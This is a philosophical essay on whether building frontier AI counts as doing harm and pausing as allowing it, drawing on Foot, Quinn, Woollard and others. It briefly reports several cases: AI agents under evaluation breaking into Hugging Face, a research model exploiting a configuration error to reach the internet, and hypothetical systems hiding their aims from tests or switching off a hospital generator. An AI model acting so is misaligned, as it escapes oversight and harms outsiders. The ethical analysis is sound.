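# Doing and Allowing Harm to Future People: Building or Pausing Frontier AI

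## The question and the distinction behind it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A company that could train the next generation of these systems, or a government that could stop it, has roughly two options, to build or to pause. Building here means training and releasing systems more capable than any before, without waiting for further safety work. Pausing means stopping or delaying that training and release for a limited time, whether a company, an industry or a state makes the decision. The choice affects both people alive now and people who will live later and have no say in it.

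Companies already face this choice. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off pretraining (the first, general stage of training) for its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI delayed training of its own in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slower pace instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible.

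Much of the public dispute is about quantities, such as how likely a catastrophe is and how large the benefits would be. Moral philosophers also ask whether it is worse to cause a harm than to let one happen, which could matter even if the quantities were equal. Amodei comes close to raising this question in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). "Not building the technology deprives humanity of benefits", he wrote, "while building it too fast is reckless". On this description, not building withholds something from people, while building too fast exposes them to danger. Amodei doesn't base a moral principle on this contrast, and he adds that not building may simply leave AI to authoritarian powers. Many people would, though. If building does something to later generations and pausing only leaves something undone, pausing seems to start with a moral advantage.

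### A boulder and a jeep

The distinction comes from a literature of small, artificial cases. Philippa Foot began the current debate in 1967, and many of the cases since then keep the outcome the same and vary only the agent's connection to it. *If This Is My Body* (Woollard 2013) gives a pair of such cases. A poisonous snake has bitten Bob, who will die unless he gets to a hospital at once.

In Non-Interpose, a boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get out of its path. Bob could stop the boulder by driving his car in front of it, but then he would reach the hospital too late. He does not stop it, and the boulder kills Victor. In Push, the boulder is sitting in the middle of the road and blocks Bob's only route. Bob pushes it, and it rolls down the slope and kills Victor.

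In both cases, Bob can survive only if Victor dies. Most people nevertheless think that Bob may let the boulder roll in Non-Interpose but may not push it in Push. According to Woollard, this is because Bob does harm to Victor by pushing the boulder, but merely allows harm by keeping his car out of the way.

Bob is acting to save himself, which might affect our judgement. A second pair of cases, from Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, removes self-interest. You are a mountain rescue worker driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital. On the way you see Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If you stop to free him, Alistair and Bryan will die. It seems at least permissible to drive on. Suppose instead that the boulder blocks your route, and you can get through in time only by pushing it onto Charlie. That does not seem permissible, although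 the numbers are the same. Saving two lives seems to justify letting one man die, but not killing him.

Foot's case Rescue raises the number of lives at stake to five. In the version in *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019), you are hurrying to a beach in your jeep to save five people from the incoming tide. The only route that will get you there in time is a narrow, rocky path, and someone walking on it will not be able to get out of your way. To save the five, you must run her over and kill her. Most people believe that it would be wrong to drive on.

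Rescue is closer to the AI choice than Push is. Bob pushes the boulder only for his own sake, while the driver of the jeep has a good cause, as does a developer who expects AI to cure diseases. The cases are only partly alike, since the driver knows that she will kill someone and the developer only risks it. None of these works is about AI, so applying their cases to building or pausing it is an inference that the philosophers have not endorsed.

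### The doctrine and its two halves

The doctrine of doing and allowing is the claim that the moral reason against doing a harm is stronger than the reason against allowing an equal harm. According to Unruh's thesis, *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations* (2020), Warren Quinn seems to have been the first to use the name. Her thesis comes closest to this report's question because she defends the doctrine as a guide to decisions with distant consequences, including the development of technology.

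The doctrine compares doing harm with allowing equal harm, such as killing someone with letting someone die, or injuring someone with failing to prevent a similar injury. It does not imply that doing a slight harm is worse than allowing a disaster.

Philosophers often put the same idea by saying that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. This doesn't quite mean that people who do harm behave worse, because how much it takes to justify an act is separate from how much blame someone deserves for acting without justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts an example from Quinn. You have a right that neither the police nor ordinary citizens enter your home without your permission. Your right against the police is easier to override, yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, the worse offence. By the same reasoning, a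 government that paused AI on a whim, and so let many people die for lack of a treatment, might deserve as much blame as a company that released a dangerous system on a whim.

The doctrine includes a constraint and a permission. The constraint is against doing harm, and it can hold even when the harm would prevent more harm or bring more good. It stops the driver in Rescue. The permission allows people to let some harm happen when preventing it would ask too much of them, so Bob may keep his car out of the boulder's path. Foot had both in view when she remarked that we regard murdering someone for the price of a winter coat as worse than buying the coat with money we might have sent to Oxfam. Woollard argues that anyone who gives up the doctrine has to revise ordinary morality to say either that people may kill to protect their personal projects or that they must make constant sacrifices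 to save the lives of strangers.

Most people accept that doing harm is sometimes permissible, as in killing in self-defence, and Quinn thought that strong enough considerations could override the right against harm. Allowing harm can also be appalling, as when parents let their children die by failing to feed them.

The permission fits the AI case badly. Bob and the buyer of the coat avoid a sacrifice by not helping, whereas a company that pauses usually makes one. OpenAI spoke of a "real competitive cost" when it described its September pause, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Such a company cannot easily say that helping would have demanded too much of it. It has a better defence in saying, like the driver who stops her jeep, that going on would have meant harming someone. So the case for pausing rests mostly on the constraint.

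### Why benefits need a principle of their own

The doctrine alone does not imply the verdict in Rescue, as Shelly Kagan pointed out in 1989 and MacAskill and Mogensen accept. The doctrine compares doing harm with allowing harm. But the driver who continues along the path harms one person and also saves five, and saving them is something she does. To know whether she should stop, we need to know how doing harm compares with doing good, which the doctrine leaves open.

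Some invented numbers show the gap. Let killing one person count 20 against an act, and let allowing one person to die count 1, which easily satisfies the doctrine. If the driver stops, she allows five deaths, which counts 5. If she goes on, she kills one person, which counts 20, so it seems she should stop. Now suppose that actively saving a life also counts 20, but in favour of an act. Going on then has 100 in its favour and 20 against, so the driver ought to run the walker over.

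Kagan's remedy is a second principle, which MacAskill and Mogensen call the harm-benefit asymmetry. It holds that the reason against doing a harm is stronger than the reason for providing a benefit of equal size. If saving a life counts as 1, the reasons for going on total 5 and the reasons against total 20, which restores the ordinary verdict.

The same gap exists for AI. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A developer who shares that belief can accept that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but argue that building AI also does enormous good. Only someone who also accepts the harm-benefit asymmetry has a principled reply, which is that saving a thousand lives does not make up for taking a thousand others.

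Both principles are claims about which reason is stronger, but neither specifies how much stronger. The answer in Rescue depends on the size of that gap. If killing one person counted only four times as much as saving one, the driver should go on, because she would save five. A constraint can hold against very large benefits only if the gap is very large, so someone could accept both principles in a mild form and still favour building if the expected benefits were large enough.

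A defender of building might try to offset the special weight of doing harm by claiming that doing good has special weight too. Perhaps we have more reason to benefit people ourselves than to let others benefit them, and the difference is as great as that between doing and allowing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reject this with a case they call Medicine. You can use the only vial of a drug to save one person, or leave it for someone else, who will use it to save five people you cannot reach. Clearly you should leave it. But if saving people yourself had that much extra weight, you should use the vial to save the one. If they are right, a developer can count the cures its systems bring as a benefit of building, but they don't count for more because the developer delivered them itself when another could have done so.

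### The argument under test

The idea that pausing starts with an advantage can now be stated as a five-step argument, with the conclusion as the fifth step.

1. Building that ends in catastrophe does harm to future people.
2. Pausing at most allows harm.
3. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.
4. A risk of doing harm inherits this standing, so that it is harder to justify than an equal risk of allowing harm.
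5. So building needs far more justification than pausing does, even at equal expected cost.

The expected harm of an option is the sum of the sizes of the harms that might follow from it, each multiplied by its probability.

Step 4 is there because no developer knows that its next system will end in catastrophe. Uncertainty by itself does not turn a doing into an allowing. If someone adds small amounts of poison to her victim's meals and he dies, she has killed him, even if he had a 20 per cent chance of surviving. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this point with a similar example. This tells us how to classify the act after he dies, but it is harder to say how much the chance of such an outcome should count beforehand. MacAskill and Mogensen adopt a method that Seth Lazar has proposed. The agent ranks the possible outcomes by how strongly her moral reasons favour them, taking into account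 the difference between doing and allowing. She then weights each outcome by its probability.

Suppose, using invented figures again, that building carries a one in a hundred chance of killing a million people, and that a pause would certainly let ten thousand people die of diseases that AI would have cured in time. Each option then carries ten thousand expected deaths. A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their outcomes, would consider the two equally bad if nothing else were at stake. But if killing counts twenty times as much as letting die, a pause would have to let 200,000 people die, rather than 10,000, to be as bad as building. The "far" in the conclusion depends entirely on the figure of twenty, which steps 1 to 4 don't provide.

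Each step is open to dispute. Other people's decisions often come between training a model and a catastrophe, which makes it less clear that the developer did the harm. The choice between building and pausing also changes who will be born, so it may leave none of those people worse off than they would otherwise have been (the non-identity problem). Step 2 assumes that a pause only lets illnesses and other dangers continue. Consequentialists reject step 3. Unruh, who defends the doctrine, counts risk and unpredictable long-term harm among the serious challenges to it.

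The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that some people sort cases into doings and allowings partly by how wrong the behaviour seems to them. Step 3 then becomes true by definition and uninformative. A critic who calls building a doing because she already thinks it reckless has assumed her conclusion. A developer also can't escape step 1 by saying that it meant no harm, because people can do harm without meaning to, as when a driver kills someone without noticing.

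Someone can accept the whole argument and still think building is right in some circumstances. The constraint can be overridden if a pause would allow something bad enough to happen, such as authoritarian states building frontier AI first, as Amodei fears. They can also think there are serious moral reasons against a pause. In the invented example, ten thousand people die during the pause, and whoever orders it has to justify letting them die, though the justification need not be as strong as one for killing them.

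## Whether building frontier AI counts as doing harm

Step 1 of the argument is that building frontier AI does harm to future people if it ends in catastrophe. A developer could reject this while admitting that the catastrophe would not have happened without its work. A murder would not have happened without the murderer's parents either, but nobody thinks they committed it. For the developer to count as doing the harm, its work must be more closely connected to the catastrophe than the parents are to the murder.

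A trained model can lead to harm in several ways. The system might act harmfully without anyone directing it to, a user might use it to cause harm, or people might be harmed because the developer left out safeguards it should have added. The developer's connection to the victim differs in each case, so the question of whether building the model counts as doing harm may not have a single answer.

### Three accounts of doing harm

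Philippa Foot started from the way a coroner traces a death to a particular chain of events, and asked how the agent is related to that chain. It matters, she wrote, whether people die from "a sequence that we originate or one that we allow to continue". Woollard notes that Foot later counted sustaining a sequence, or keeping it going when it would otherwise have ended, as doing harm too. So on Foot's account, people do harm if they start or sustain a harmful sequence. They merely allow harm if they fail to stop a sequence, or if they remove an obstacle that was holding it back, which Foot called enabling.

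Warren Quinn raised a difficulty. A man who usually refuels his elderly neighbour's furnace rushes off one day to save some friends, and the neighbour dies. The man has allowed the death, although the neighbour hardly seemed to be in danger before the man left. Woollard replies that the sequence leading to the death only has to be suitably independent of the agent's behaviour, as it is here, and that the timing is irrelevant. She concedes that Foot never explained what this independence consists in.

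Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, based his account on the difference between action and inaction. Someone does harm, or exercises what he called harmful positive agency, if their most direct contribution to the harm is an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one contribution is less direct than another if it matters only because it explains the other. When the mountain rescuer drives past Charlie to get two men to hospital, the driving contributes to Charlie's death only by explaining why the rescuer did not free him. The rescuer's most direct contribution is therefore a failure to act, whereas pushing the boulder onto Charlie would be an action.

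Quinn thought a person can also do harm through the actions of some objects. In his example, a passenger could stop a train before it runs over someone tied to the track, but lets it run on because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thought this passenger kills, because the train is acting on his behalf. Quinn would judge the case differently if the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it. Critics complain that Quinn says too little about what makes something an action, which we must already know to use his account.

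Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and tries to fill the gap. She calls facts that are suited to be part of a sequence "substantial", and treats other facts as normally only background conditions for it. Her main examples of substantial facts are positive facts, meaning facts that something is the case rather than that it is not. The fact that a boulder rolled down the hill is part of the sequence that killed Victor, while the fact that no wall stood in its way is a background condition. An agent does harm if a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence leading to the harm, and merely allows harm if all the relevant facts about that behaviour are background conditions.

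This means someone can allow harm even by acting vigorously. Suppose Bob's car happens to be parked in the boulder's path, and he drives it away to get to hospital. His driving matters to Victor's death only because it left the path clear, and the absence of a car is a negative fact, so Bob allows the death. But if the car belonged to Victor, Bob would be taking away Victor's protection, which Woollard counts as doing harm.

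Applying these accounts to a trained model again goes beyond the cases for which the philosophers developed them.

### A system that acts by itself

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that about 700 agents joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

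The break-in was far from a catastrophe, but a catastrophe could happen the same way, with a company running its own systems and those systems harming outsiders. On all three accounts, the company does the harm in such a case, even if it didn't want to, unless the system's own choices break the connection between the company and the harm. On Foot's account, the company started the sequence, because the outsiders faced no such attack until it trained and ran the system. Quinn's test gives the same result, because training and running a system are actions, and they contribute to the harm in more ways than by explaining why the company failed to do something else. On Woollard's account, we can describe the whole chain in positive facts: the company trained the system, the company ran it, and the system did the damage.

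There is an exception. Suppose hospitals come to rely on a company's system to read their scans, and it stops working. Patients die because they have lost help that the company was providing. This looks more like Bob driving his own car out of the boulder's path. Step 1 would be much harder to apply to a disaster in which people suffered because a system they depended on had stopped than to one in which the system attacked them.

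### Harm that passes through a user

Suppose a user plans an attack with a model's help, carries it out and kills people. The user starts the attack, and it seems natural to say that the user did the killing and the developer only supplied a tool. Quinn would have agreed in many such cases. MacAskill and Mogensen report his suggestion that the doctrine should not cover harms that are far from our own conduct and more directly traceable to the wrongdoing of someone closer to them. Woollard is also cautious. The chain from developer to victim may contain only positive facts, but she says we don't typically describe someone as doing harm when the sequence ran wholly through another person's independent will.

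In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) describes the common view behind this caution. People tend to think that responsibility weakens when it passes through someone else, as if that person were a resistor in an electrical circuit. Anglo-American law includes versions of this idea, though the legal scholar Sanford Kadish admitted that its source was "a bit mysterious". Qiao and Lagnado found some experimental evidence that the view is common. When one agent instructed another to carry out a harmful action, participants judged the one who carried it out to be more causally responsible, more blameworthy and more deserving of punishment. This shows that people hold the instructor less responsible than the person who acted, which is compatible with thinking that both did harm.

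MacAskill and Mogensen use a case called Arms Trader to argue that you can do harm, in the doctrine's sense, even when the harm results from another person's choice. A brutal dictatorship wants to buy a large quantity of weapons from you. You foresee that it will use them to oppress and murder civilians, and you know that if you refuse, it will buy them from a less scrupulous competitor. It seems clear that you should refuse. The doctrine can explain this only if selling the weapons counts as doing harm, even though the dictator gives the orders.

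They also explain why we hesitate to say that the seller "did" it. Saying that someone killed a person usually suggests that the killer was directly involved. Yet we say that Hitler and Stalin killed millions, because everybody knows that they acted through others. Foot similarly remarked that "having someone killed is not strictly *killing* him", but added that it seems just the same morally.

The arms trader example is a good reply to the view that a human choice always breaks the causal chain, but it leaves open whether some choices do. The arms trader has one customer and knows what that customer will do. A company that releases a general-purpose model has millions of users, most of them harmless, and usually can't tell in advance which of them will misuse it. Shopkeepers who sell kitchen knives are in a similar position, and we don't say that they do harm when a customer stabs someone.

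Blomberg argues that a man who has a rival killed through another free agent is as fully blameworthy as if he had shot the rival himself. Unlike that man, an AI company does not want its users to kill people. Bazargan-Forward describes a case without any such intention, in which an employee of a construction company carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight and a vandal takes it for a joyride, damaging property. If the vandal escapes, the property owners may demand compensation from the employee. The employee also has a complaint against the vandal for making the employee's mistake contribute to something the employee rejects.

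The careless employee resembles a developer that releases a model without thinking hard enough about who will use it. However, the case shows only that he owes the victims something, and someone can owe compensation without having done the harm. To establish step 1 this way, a critic of building needs a case closer to Arms Trader, such as a company that sells access to a customer it has good reason to suspect, after its own tests have shown that the model can help with a particular kind of attack. A company that took reasonable care and did not expect the misuse has a much better claim that the user did the harm.

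### Whether the system could break the chain

If a human user's intervention can sometimes mean that the developer didn't do the harm, perhaps an AI system's can too. Its developer might say, "The agents did this, not us." We can assess this claim with a test from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, which Bazargan-Forward quotes. They wrote that what normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility is the "free, deliberate and informed intervention of a second person". That second person must not be acting together with the first, and must intend the harm or recklessly risk it.

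An AI system might satisfy parts of this test. If it can plan its steps and predict their results, its conduct is in some sense deliberate and informed. But it is doubtful that any current system is a person. Its conduct also does not seem independent of the developer in the way a vandal's conduct is independent of the employee who left the keys. The developer chose the training that gave the system its dispositions, whereas the employee did nothing to form the vandal's character. And an agent that does damage while working on a task the developer gave it is hardly acting independently.

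If the system fails the test, the right comparison is with another of Bazargan-Forward's cases, in which the employee forgets to lock the bulldozer's parking brake when gales are forecast, and the wind pushes the machine backward into something. No one else is there to take over the responsibility. Quinn's train case is similar, since the passenger can't shift the killing onto the train.

If future systems do pass, and count as persons who choose freely, the developer would be to them roughly what the arms trader is to the dictator. The dictator's free choice does not absolve the trader. The developer's foresight would matter, as it does with human users. If a system hid its aims during testing, its developer might be like an employer whom a job applicant has deceived. But that defence would be weak if the developer knew that its tests could not detect such deception and went ahead anyway.

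According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frances Kamm holds that machines can violate a victim's moral status just as human agents can. That would make harm by an AI system more than an accident, but it leaves open whether the developer also did the harm. The entry also reports Woollard's 2023 view that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet. If she is right, laws and customs may partly settle which harms count as the designer's doing and which as the user's. This uncertainty affects misuse most. It matters less when a company's own system attacks people without instructions, because a convention under which nobody had done harm in that case would be strange.

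### Missing safeguards

If a developer leaves out a safeguard that would have saved someone's life, the developer might say that it merely failed to prevent the death, because leaving something out is an inaction.

In the boulder case, Woollard treats the absence of a wall between the boulder and Victor as a background condition, but Bob still did harm because he pushed the boulder. Similarly, a missing safeguard doesn't stop the release of an AI system from counting as doing harm. On Woollard's account, the release would be a background condition only if it mattered to the harm solely through some negative fact, but it also matters through what the system goes on to do. On Quinn's test, too, the release contributes to the harm directly, not merely by explaining why the safeguard was missing. On Foot's account, the company has started the sequence that the safeguard should have stopped.

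The answer changes when the danger comes from somewhere else. Jeff McMahan imagined a man who jumps from a burning building, under which a firefighter has placed a free-standing net. If the man's enemy takes the net away, the enemy does harm. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he merely allows the man to die. McMahan argues that removing a barrier counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and it either is not yet in use or requires him to do more to keep it in place. Woollard thinks it matters more whose net it is. On the usual reading of Foot, removing a barrier always counts as allowing harm, while Quinn's account seems to make it always count as doing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third option, from Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland, which treats enabling harm as a separate category. They think people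 must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it.

An AI company that withdraws a free tool for detecting other people's computer attacks is in roughly the firefighter's position. A company that strips a safety filter from its own model is in a different position, because it also created the danger that the filter contained. If a company's AI system switches off a hospital's backup generator, the system removes protection that belongs to the victims. On Woollard's account, the absence of power would then be part of the harmful sequence, and so would the company's conduct.

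Suppose a company learns of a flaw only after release, as often happens, and neither fixes it nor warns anyone. In a similar case from the encyclopedia, a woman in the morning poisons a teapot that a man drinks from every afternoon, and she still has time to warn him. If she stays silent, she lets her earlier act become a killing, though the silence is not itself a killing. Jason Hanna argues that this silence lies somewhere between doing and allowing. If she must choose between warning her victim and saving five strangers from drowning, she must warn her victim. But she may not run over an innocent person on a mountain path to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink from the pot.

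For AI, this suggests that a company has a stronger duty to recall its own dangerous system than to protect people from other dangers, but that this duty does not permit it to harm someone new in the process. Quinn might go further if the company leaves the system running because it wants the income, since it would then resemble the passenger who lets the train run on to his destination. However we classify the company's silence, it has still done harm if the system it released hurts someone, just as the poisoner has killed his victim once the victim drinks the tea.

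### A path too obscure to follow

Woollard's account might seem to clear developers of doing harm on a technicality. As MacAskill and Mogensen describe her 2015 book, an agent does harm only if every link between the agent's behaviour and the harm is substantial, or counts as substantial in relation to that harm. The path from a training run to a disaster decades later could have a great many links. If there were a thousand, and each independently had a 99 per cent chance of qualifying, the chance that all of them qualified would be only about 1 in 23,000. It would then be very unlikely that the developer did harm, however clearly the disaster could be traced to its model.

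MacAskill and Mogensen answer with a case they call Mystery Box. An illusionist invites you on stage, beside a huge sealed box with a button on top. He says it contains a machine with millions of mechanisms, and that nobody knows how it works. He does know that if you press the button, the machine will run and the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you press it and she dies, you have clearly killed her, even though you don't know how the machine caused her death.

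So something must be wrong with the calculation. MacAskill and Mogensen leave open whether the mistake lies in the probabilities or in requiring every link to qualify. Separately, *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, argues that her account seems unable to explain some clear cases of doing harm. If so, showing that some link fails her test would do little to prove that a developer is not doing harm.

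So a developer can't excuse itself just because nobody can explain how its model produced the harmful behaviour. But the case has limits. You know that pressing the button will kill someone, while a developer only risks a disaster. That difference matters when deciding whether to act, but not when judging afterwards who did the harm. The box also contains only machinery, so the developer can still raise the questions about users if the path from the model to the disaster runs through thousands of people who each make their own choices. Woollard adds that we don't typically say someone did harm if the harm depended on a series of unlikely coincidences. This might apply to a freak accident, but not to a danger that the company's own staff had predicted.

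### If a rival would have built it anyway

A developer might still object that stopping would have achieved nothing, because a competitor was about to build the same system. Some philosophers have proposed tests that would support this defence. Shelly Kagan considered one on which an agent does the harm only if the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed.

Frances Howard-Snyder gave a counterexample. An assassin named Sassan is about to shoot Victor, while another assassin, Baxter, waits across the street and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan shoots, and Victor dies. Victor would have died anyway, but Sassan obviously killed him. Woollard traces the problem to a hidden assumption that someone does a harm only if it wouldn't have happened without them. We already know this is false from other cases of causation, in which one cause produces an effect before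 a backup can produce the same effect.

Unruh distinguishes between making a difference to a harm and causally contributing to it, which the replaceability defence conflates. She thinks there is a moral reason against behaviour that does either. A developer with a perfect substitute makes no difference to the harm but still contributes to it, whereas a company that stays out does neither. This is also why you should turn down the dictator in Arms Trader, even though your competitor will make the sale. If you refuse, as MacAskill and Mogensen put it, you will not have been an active party to the victims' suffering.

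The defence can be restated in terms of what counts as harm. On the counterfactual account, an act harms someone only if that person would have been better off had the act not been done. On this account, Sassan did not harm Victor by killing him if Baxter would otherwise have killed him at exactly the same moment. A developer could likewise admit that it did a great deal but deny that any of it was harm. I think it is more natural to treat Sassan's case as a problem for the counterfactual account.

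If the defence worked for Sassan, it would also have worked for Baxter had Baxter fired first. Two killers could then protect each other from blame simply by both being ready to fire.

The defence that a rival would build the same system anyway may also fail on the facts, because rivals are rarely exact substitutes. If the nearest competitor is a year behind, a company that goes ahead may bring a disaster forward by a year, depriving the victims of a year of life and a year in which someone might have found a way to prevent it. The company's progress may also push the competitor to move faster.

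People who work at AI companies often make a different claim, that they change things for the better. One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable has argued online that this work reduces existential risk on balance. They put the chance that it is a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25 per cent, and thought that similar work at other AI companies was probably quite bad for the world. Amodei's worry about authoritarian powers leads to a similar defence. But a company that takes part to prevent something worse is still taking part, so this defence does not challenge step 1. It has to show that the constraint on doing harm is overridden.

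The employee also said that most staff don't violate a moral rule merely by taking the job, because they don't believe their work has the effects critics fear. One critic replied that ignorance of the consequences doesn't remove responsibility, and that people who work hard for a company that turns out to be a fraud, for example, should help repair the damage. Another compared AI companies unfavourably with tobacco companies, and pointed out that AI staff have heard the warnings, including from their own chief executives. The employee conceded that many people in the industry could fairly be accused of negligence or wilful ignorance.

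Much of this dispute is about blame. An engineer's sincere belief that the work is safe may reduce the blame, but it doesn't change what the engineer helped to do. But each engineer does only a small part of the work, and executives decide what to release, so it is easier to say that the company did the harm than that any one employee did.

### Where step 1 holds

The table gives the most plausible verdict on the developer for each route, assuming that the harm has in fact occurred.

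| Route to the victim | Foot | Quinn | Woollard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system acts harmfully by itself | Doing | Doing | Doing |
| A user misuses the system | Unclear, since the user starts the attack | Often exempt, if the harm is remote and traces more directly to the user's wrongdoing | Doing, unless the harm runs wholly through the user's independent will |
| The developer's own system lacks safeguards | Doing, if the system itself does the damage | Doing, if the system itself does the damage | Doing, if the system itself does the damage |

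If the missing safeguard would have stopped a user, the case belongs in the row on misuse. In misuse cases, step 1 is most plausible when the developer could foresee the particular misuse and supplied the user anyway. The argument against building is therefore stronger for catastrophes in which people lose control of AI systems than for those in which people use the systems to attack one another.

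## Whether pausing counts as allowing harm

Step 2 of the argument is that pausing at most allows harm. This doesn't follow from the fact that a company that pauses has stopped doing something, because people can do harm while keeping still, and many pauses also involve action. A legislature that bans training acts on other people, and a company that recalls a system takes it away from its users.

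### Harm by keeping still

Jonathan Bennett's account of the distinction, developed most fully in *The Act Itself* (1995), classifies the facts about a person's behaviour that help to explain a harm. Such a fact is negative if most of the ways the person could have behaved would have made it true, and positive if most would have made it false. The classification does not depend on whether the person moves. If a woman on a pier throws no rope to a drowning man, that fact is negative, because it would also have been true if she had gone home, sung or lain down to sleep. If she had pushed him in, that fact would be positive, because very few of the movements open to her would have amounted to pushing him.

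Bennett classifies a case by finding the least specific fact about the person's behaviour that completes the explanation of the harm. The person made the harm happen if that fact is positive, and allowed it if the fact is negative.

On Bennett's test, keeping still can count as doing harm. In Earthquake, a tremor knocks you over on top of a small child, who will suffocate if you stay where you are. Almost any movement would let the child breathe, so only a tiny share of the ways you could behave would lead to the death, and you do harm if you lie still. Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* describes a similar case from Woollard, who also thinks that lying still can be part of the harmful sequence, because saying that you lay still specifies exactly how you behaved. In Explosion, a version of one of Bennett's own examples, Henry stands in a sealed room with fine metallic dust hanging in the air.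 If he stays still, the dust will settle and close an electric circuit, causing an explosion that kills someone. Any movement would disturb the dust and prevent this. On Bennett's test, Henry makes the explosion happen by standing still.

So a company can't show that it merely allowed a harm by pointing out that it did nothing. But Bennett's test usually favours a company that pauses. If someone dies of a disease that the next AI system would have helped to cure, the relevant fact is that the company did not train the system. That would also have been true if the company had spent the money on offices, salaries or a dividend, so the fact is negative and the company allowed the death.

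The same test gives a different result for a state. If a legislature bans training, the ban explains why there is no cure. The fact that the legislature banned training is positive, because most of its alternatives would have left companies free to train. A state that imposes a pause therefore seems to make the patient's death happen, whereas a company that pauses allows it.

However, I wouldn't put much weight on the counting. Bennett was comparing ways in which a body can move, and there is no obvious way to count the options of a company or a parliament. If moratoriums, licences and limits on computing power count as separate options, restrictions make up a larger share of what a legislature could do than if they count as one. The test also goes wrong if we reverse Explosion, so that any movement sets off the bomb. If Henry scratches his nose, the fact that he moved is negative, since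 nearly everything he could have done involves moving. On Bennett's test, he therefore merely allowed the explosion, although he plainly caused it.

Bennett concluded that the distinction has no moral weight of its own, so anyone who uses his test to defend step 2 has to reject that conclusion.

### A company that stops its own work

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks without any such incident. It wanted to meet a higher standard of safety and will wait beyond January if it is not satisfied by then, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its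 latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

OpenAI interrupted work in progress, while Anthropic put off starting. That difference can't matter to a patient waiting for a cure, because neither company has put the patient in danger and each has only held back its own help. OpenAI's pause might look more like doing harm if that simply meant causing harm by acting, since somebody had to give the order to stop. But a swimmer who turns back halfway to a drowning man lets him drown, as does one who never enters the water. It would be different if the swimmer had first told other rescuers to stay on the beach.

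A promise would make pausing harder to justify. Unruh notes that promises make allowing harm harder to justify in general, just as failing to save a friend is harder to justify than failing to save a stranger. If a company had promised a hospital a new system by December and then paused, the hospital could complain about the delay. The company would have broken its word, but it would still have allowed the patients' illnesses to continue rather than harmed the patients itself.

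Some of what a company holds back may already exist. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. This is like a chemist withholding a new drug until testing is complete. Handing over the drug would take less effort than inventing it, so the chemist needs a better reason for withholding it than for not inventing it, and doubts about its safety are a good one.

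A pause of this kind may also delay benefits by less than its full length. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, reports that in the group's model Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. If useful capabilities are delayed by about the same amount, patients would lose a few days rather than six weeks.

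### Taking back a system people rely on

The hospital that depends on an AI system to read its scans already has the help, unlike a patient waiting for a cure. Jeff McMahan's *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) includes two cases in which aid is already working, as well as the case of the firefighter's net, which was not yet in use.

McMahan distinguishes two cases in which someone withdraws protection they had provided. In the first, a Dutch boy plugs a crack in a dike with his finger. After many hours nobody has come to help, and he leaves because he is bored and hungry. The dike bursts and the flood kills many people. In the second, a worker seals a broken factory pipe, which stops poison from getting into the water supply. A year later he removes the seal, and people die. McMahan thinks the boy lets the townspeople die, because his protection needed his continued effort,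 whereas the worker kills, because the seal needed nothing more from him.

A company that runs a model on its own servers is in much the same position as the boy. Every scan the model reads uses the company's chips, electricity and staff, so if the company shuts the model down, it stops providing help. But if the hospital has downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it operates, and runs it on its own computers, the system works without the company. If the company then disables it remotely, it does what the worker did to the pipe.

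But a company that switches off its own servers is not always merely allowing harm. On Woollard's view, it matters whom the protection belongs to, and if the hospital has paid for a year of service, the help may already partly belong to the hospital. The company may also have led the hospital to give up protection it would otherwise have had. Suppose the hospital dismissed its radiologists because the company assured it that the system would keep running. If the company then shuts the system down without notice, patients will be worse off than if the company had never offered to help. The Dutch boy would have done something similar if he had told the townspeople not to repair the dike and then walked away. The company could avoid much of this problem by giving the hospital time to hire radiologists again.

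The pauses of 2026 hardly tested this, because the people who lost access worked at the companies. OpenAI suspended both internal use of its frontier models and reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Sambad English reports that Anthropic limited internal use of one model during testing. A future pause that covered systems in hospitals or power stations would be much harder to classify as a whole, because the company might be allowing harm to some users and doing harm to others.

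### A state that forbids others to build

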